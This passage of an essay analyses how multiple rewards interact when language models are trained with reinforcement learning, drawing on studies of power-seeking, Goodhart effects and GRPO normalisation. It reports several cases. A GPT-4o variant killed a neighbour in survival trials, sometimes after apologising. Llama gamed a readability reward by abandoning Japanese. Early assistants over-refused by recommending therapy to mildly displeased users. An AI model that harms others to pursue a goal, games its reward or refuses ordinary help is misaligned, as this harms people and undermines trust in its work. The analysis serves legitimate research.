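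Tarsney's strictest definitions suggest a partial reply. If an agent can enter Dreamland later without losing anything by waiting, staying out for now keeps open every option inside and outside Dreamland, so the number of states in Dreamland makes no difference. The reply doesn't work if the offer expires, because the agent then has to give up one set of options for the other, and Tarsney's definitions may not rank the two sets.

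Thorstad's third and most serious objection is that the theorems count what would happen if an agent's rewards were shuffled among states, but designers don't choose rewards by shuffling. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to swap these numbers on paper doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

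Tarsney doesn't really dispute this. He says he has not argued that the goals of actual AI systems will be random or close to random. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about, but a figure like that has to come from evidence about training, not from the theorems.

Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that language models understand instructions better than the simple agents in many examples of misaligned goals, but it is weaker evidence about what they will do. In Masumori and Ikegami's trials without food, a version of the same model killed its neighbour 83.3% of the time, sometimes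 after sending an apology.

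## Measuring the interaction when several rewards train one model

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they can measure how two rewards interact instead of deriving it from formulas. The default is the model before this training. The budget is the number of training steps, or how far training may move the model's behaviour from its starting point. The developers train one copy on R1 alone, one on R2 alone and one on both, then score every copy on both rewards.

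The scores in the next table are invented. Each single-reward run lasts 1,000 steps. The mixed run lasts 2,000 and alternates between the rewards.

| Run (R1, R2) | No interaction | Weak negative | Strong negative | Antagonistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (40, 40) | (40, 40) | (40, 40) | (40, 40) |
| R1 only | (60, 40) | (60, 40) | (60, 30) | (60, 20) |
| R2 only | (40, 60) | (40, 60) | (30, 60) | (20, 60) |
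| Both | (60, 60) | (52, 52) | (50, 50) | (40, 40) |

In a strong interaction, R2 falls below 40 when only R1 is trained, so the single-reward runs are enough to detect it. In a weak interaction, R2 stays at 40 in that run, but 1,000 steps of R2 training raise it by 12 points in the mixed run instead of 20. The mixed run alone can't separate the two cases, because R2 ends at similar scores, 52 and 50. The mixed run also needs the full 2,000 steps. With 1,000, each reward would get only 500 steps, which could by itself explain a smaller gain.

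When training limits how far a model can move from its starting point, each equal gain in reward takes more distance than the last, even with only one reward function. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) measured this distance as KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. For much of training, reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence. The second ten points of reward therefore required about three times as much divergence as the first ten. A tester could mistake this increase for a weak negative interaction between rewards.

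### Maths, code and puzzles

Li, Pan and colleagues came close to running this test in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on maths, code and logic puzzles, and scored each run on all three. The table gives average scores in per cent. The last code score is calculated from their overall average.

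| Training | Maths | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Maths | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
| Maths and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| Maths and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 |

Training a model on maths and puzzles together raises its score on each compared with training on that task alone, so their interaction is strongly positive. Combining maths and code instead lowers each score by about 3 points compared with training on that task alone, which is a strongly negative interaction. Both scores still end well above where they were before training, so maths and code aren't antagonistic.

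Training on maths and puzzles together cut the code score by 22.6 points, although maths alone cut it by only 3.2 and puzzles alone raised it by 3.9. Testing rewards in pairs can therefore miss how two rewards together affect a third.

Some of these changes may reflect the form of the answers more than the model's ability. Li and colleagues found that training on code made the model's answers to other problems harder for the scoring software to read. In another test, a model trained on one kind of puzzle scored 3.0%, 51.8% or 64.4% on the same coding benchmark, depending on the template around the question. The gains are also suspect, because training on code raised the puzzle average but improved only one of the two benchmarks, from 0.3% to 31.2%, while the other fell from 17.9% to 13.9%.

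The runs also had different training budgets. The maths run made 12 passes through 20,000 problems, and the puzzle run made 25 passes through 7,800. The experiment can therefore suggest whether an interaction is strong, but not how much more training it takes to raise one reward because of another. The drop in the puzzle score from 62.0 to 49.8 after maths was added could come from a weak negative interaction or simply from a different amount of puzzle training.

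### The angle between gradients

Training separate copies takes a lot of compute, and comparing the rewards' gradients takes less. A reward's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that reward fastest. Let θ be the angle between two rewards' gradients, and count each reward's gain as a fraction of its gain from an equally long step along its own gradient. A step along R1's gradient then changes R2 by cos θ, and a step in the direction halfway between the two gradients changes both rewards by cos(θ/2).

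| Angle | Step along R1's gradient (R1, R2) | Step halfway between (R1, R2) |
|---|---|---|
| 60° (aligned) | (1, 0.5) | (0.87, 0.87) |
| 90° (orthogonal) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 120° (in conflict) | (1, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 180° (opposite) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

For a small step, two rewards have a strong positive interaction if the angle between their gradients is acute, and a strong negative interaction if it is obtuse. Even when the angle is obtuse, a step can still raise both rewards unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

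Recent work on language models treats obtuse angles between reward gradients as a practical problem. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) warns that adding a gradient for users' preferences to one for accuracy and completeness can damage the model's core abilities. According to *GD$^2$PO* (2026), conflicting signals often cancel out, so the model learns slowly. It groups the remedies into changing the weights, coordinating the gradients and normalising each reward separately. Its own method concentrates on answers that score well under all the rewards. This gives a cleaner signal but puts less emphasis on answers where the rewards disagree, which contain the information about the trade-off.

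*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) instead adjusts the update when gradients conflict. It proves that training converges to a point where no small change improves every objective, and it reports better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety. If a new update rule improves both objectives, part of the earlier conflict must have come from the training method.

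However, the angle is a poor guide to a whole training run because it describes only the next small step. A noisy estimate can also make rewards look independent, since two random directions among billions of parameters are almost always close to 90° apart.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain how optimising one reward, R1, can first raise another, R2, and later lower it. Like Skalse and colleagues, they represent each policy by its visit counts. The possible counts fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction through it. The angle between two rewards is measured between these directions, not between gradients in parameter space. An optimiser that starts inside the solid moves straight in R1's direction, which also raises R2 if the angle is below 90°. At a face, the policy has stopped taking some action altogether and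 can't take it any less, so the optimiser has to move along the face, and R2 may start to fall.

Suppose an agent divides its turns between three jobs. Jobs A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 0 under R1, and 4, 10 and 0 under R2. The angle between the rewards is about 47°.

| Share of turns on A, B and C | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-third each (the start) | 6 | 4.67 |
| 5/9, 4/9, 0 (the face) | 9.11 | 6.67 |
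| 1, 0, 0 (the end) | 10 | 4 |

At first, the agent gains on both rewards by giving up C. After that, it can raise R1 only by replacing B with A, which lowers R2 by more than it raises R1. R2 ends below the default, so the training test would show a strong negative interaction, although the angle at the start indicated a positive one.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated environments, using random pairs of true and proxy rewards and blends of each pair. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure counts any fall from the peak, even if the true reward stayed above its starting value. It is also weak evidence of how often proxies written by people fail, because the rewards were random.

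They also derive a rule for stopping before R2 starts to fall. Given an upper limit θ on the angle between the rewards, the optimiser stops when R1's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the example, the threshold is about 5.5 and the gain drops from 7.5 per unit before the face to 1.4 after it, so the agent stops at the face with an R2 of 6.67. The rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule must prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the angle, and most of them would have kept rising.

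### Correlation over sampled answers

The correlation between the rewards over a sample of the model's answers takes even less computation to measure. In the three-job example, the correlation is 0.68, the cosine of the 47° angle, when the agent picks the jobs equally often. Once the agent stops picking C, the correlation over the two remaining jobs is −1. The first correlation was high because both rewards are lowest for C, even though they differ on which job is best.

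Language models are prone to the same problem, because a very bad answer fails on several counts. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) train models to write code, using separate rewards for valid syntax, compiling, running and passing every test. Each depends on the one before, so a syntax error loses all four. Correlations from early in training mostly reflect such errors and may be a poor guide to the choice between two working programs. It would be safer to compute the correlation among the highest-scoring answers and recompute it as the model improves.

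This method also can't detect interactions with a reward that every sampled answer already satisfies. The reward doesn't vary across the samples, so it can't correlate with anything, but further training on another reward might still lower it.

### When one reward varies more than another

An imbalance in scale can make two rewards, R1 and R2, look more opposed than they are. If their gradients are 120° apart, following the sum of the gradients raises both rewards when the gradients are equally long, but lowers R2 when R1's gradient is five times as long as R2's.

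Many of the recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and GRPO adds up each answer's rewards. From each answer's total, it subtracts the group's average, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that answer.

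Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that the reward with the larger spread dominates the advantage. For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where σ_i is the reward's standard deviation and σ is that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward within the group before adding them makes both 0.71.

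Ichihara and colleagues tested this on three small models translating English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more.

| Model (accuracy, readability) | Before training | Rewards summed first | Each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | (0.66, 0.70) | (0.62, 0.86) | (0.69, 0.76) |
| Qwen | (0.67, 0.66) | (0.65, 0.74) | (0.67, 0.67) |
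| Llama | (0.65, 0.67) | (0.60, 0.90) | (0.66, 0.69) |

With summed rewards, accuracy fell below the default in all three models. Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote only simple English. With normalised rewards, no model lost accuracy and all three gained some readability. A strong pursuit of readability evidently harms accuracy, but the two aren't antagonistic. Llama's readability gain was 0.23 with summed rewards and only 0.02 with normalised ones, though much of the larger gain was worthless because Llama had stopped writing Japanese.

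*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools. The reward for correct calls ran from −3 to 3, and the reward for the required format was 0 or 1. Before training, 4.7% of answers had the right format. GRPO raised this to 76.3%, and normalising each reward separately raised it to 80.7%. A version of GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation ended at 0%, although it learned to make correct calls. One likely reason is that when all the answers to a prompt are equally correct, their rewards differ only in format, and the division enlarges that small difference.

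Adding rewards before normalising also discards information. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO can't distinguish answers with the same total reward, even if they do well on different rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO can also lose the size of the difference between answers. When one of two answers beats the other on a single yes-or-no reward, GRPO gives them advantages of 0.71 and −0.71. It gives them the same advantages if the better answer wins on two such rewards, whereas normalising each reward separately doubles them.

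Hu and colleagues change only the divisor. In their worked example with three rewards, the variance of one large reward makes up 91.1% of the quantity under the square root. They replace the covariances with correlations so that each reward counts equally in the divisor. This changes the size of the update for the whole group but not the ranking of the answers, so a large reward still dominates the choice between them. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the method nevertheless solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four coding benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 47.6% before training.

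Their results also show how easily a test can make two rewards appear to conflict when they don't. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO raised the share of problems solved from 3.1% to 6.6%, while the share of working programs that ran faster than a reference solution fell from 58.9% to 40.0%. The test set had 228 problems, so the speed percentages are based on about 7 programs before training and 15 after it, and the new ones probably solve harder problems. A fairer measure of the change in speed would compare programs for problems that the model could solve both times.

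### Shortage or antagonism

If a larger model or more data lets both rewards rise together, the conflict came at least partly from a resource limit. Bai and colleagues provided early evidence of this with their reward models, which they call preference models. Models trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa.

Larger models handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, the small models lacked the capacity to apply different rules to the two kinds of request. This evidence is about the models that supply the reward, not the assistants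 trained on it.

Many of the early assistants recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, because refusing is easy to learn. Their data made this worse because people had marked the more harmful of two answers, which taught the assistants what to avoid but not how to reply well to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

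For other skills, the sign of the interaction changed with model size. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered small models' scores on standard language tests, but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no worked examples. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the sign also changed when the training data became more varied. Training on one kind of puzzle lowered the code score from 67.5% to 56.1%, but adding a second kind raised it to 71.4%.

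Extra capacity doesn't help if something else is scarce. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on MATH, a broad set of competition problems, and AIME, a harder exam. Every training run normalised each reward separately.

| Test | Measure | Before training | With a length reward | Length reward only if correct |
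|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Correct | 93.6% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| MATH | Too long | 26.0% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| AIME | Correct | 55.4% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| AIME | Too long | 85.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

The limit didn't lower accuracy on MATH, where most answers already fit within it, but it did on AIME, where most answers would have exceeded it. With the plain length reward, accuracy on AIME fell by 0.4 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters that started at 29.8%, and by 6.8 points for the more capable Qwen3-4B, which started at 63.7%.

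The last column shows that shortage explains only part of the loss. When short answers earned a reward only if they were also correct, AIME accuracy rose above the default and the model gave far fewer overlong answers than before training. Halving the weight of the plain length reward barely changed the number of overlong answers, because the model still maximised the easier reward.

The result can also depend on when the interaction is measured. In the smallest model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 steps while correctness fell. With separate normalisation, correctness later recovered, so a test at step 100 would have found a conflict that further training largely removed. The reward that looks easiest does not always level off first. In a tool-calling experiment in *SAW* (2026), correctness levelled off quickly while format was still changing.

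Some conflicts between rewards remain however large the model is. If someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, an answer that fully serves the request is harmful. Bai and colleagues hoped that models would learn to explain why such a request is harmful. An explanation is more useful than a bare refusal, but it still isn't what the person asked for. Most requests involve no such conflict, so averaging over all requests can make a conflict on a few look like a mild trade-off on all of them. Scoring the two kinds of request separately would show the difference.
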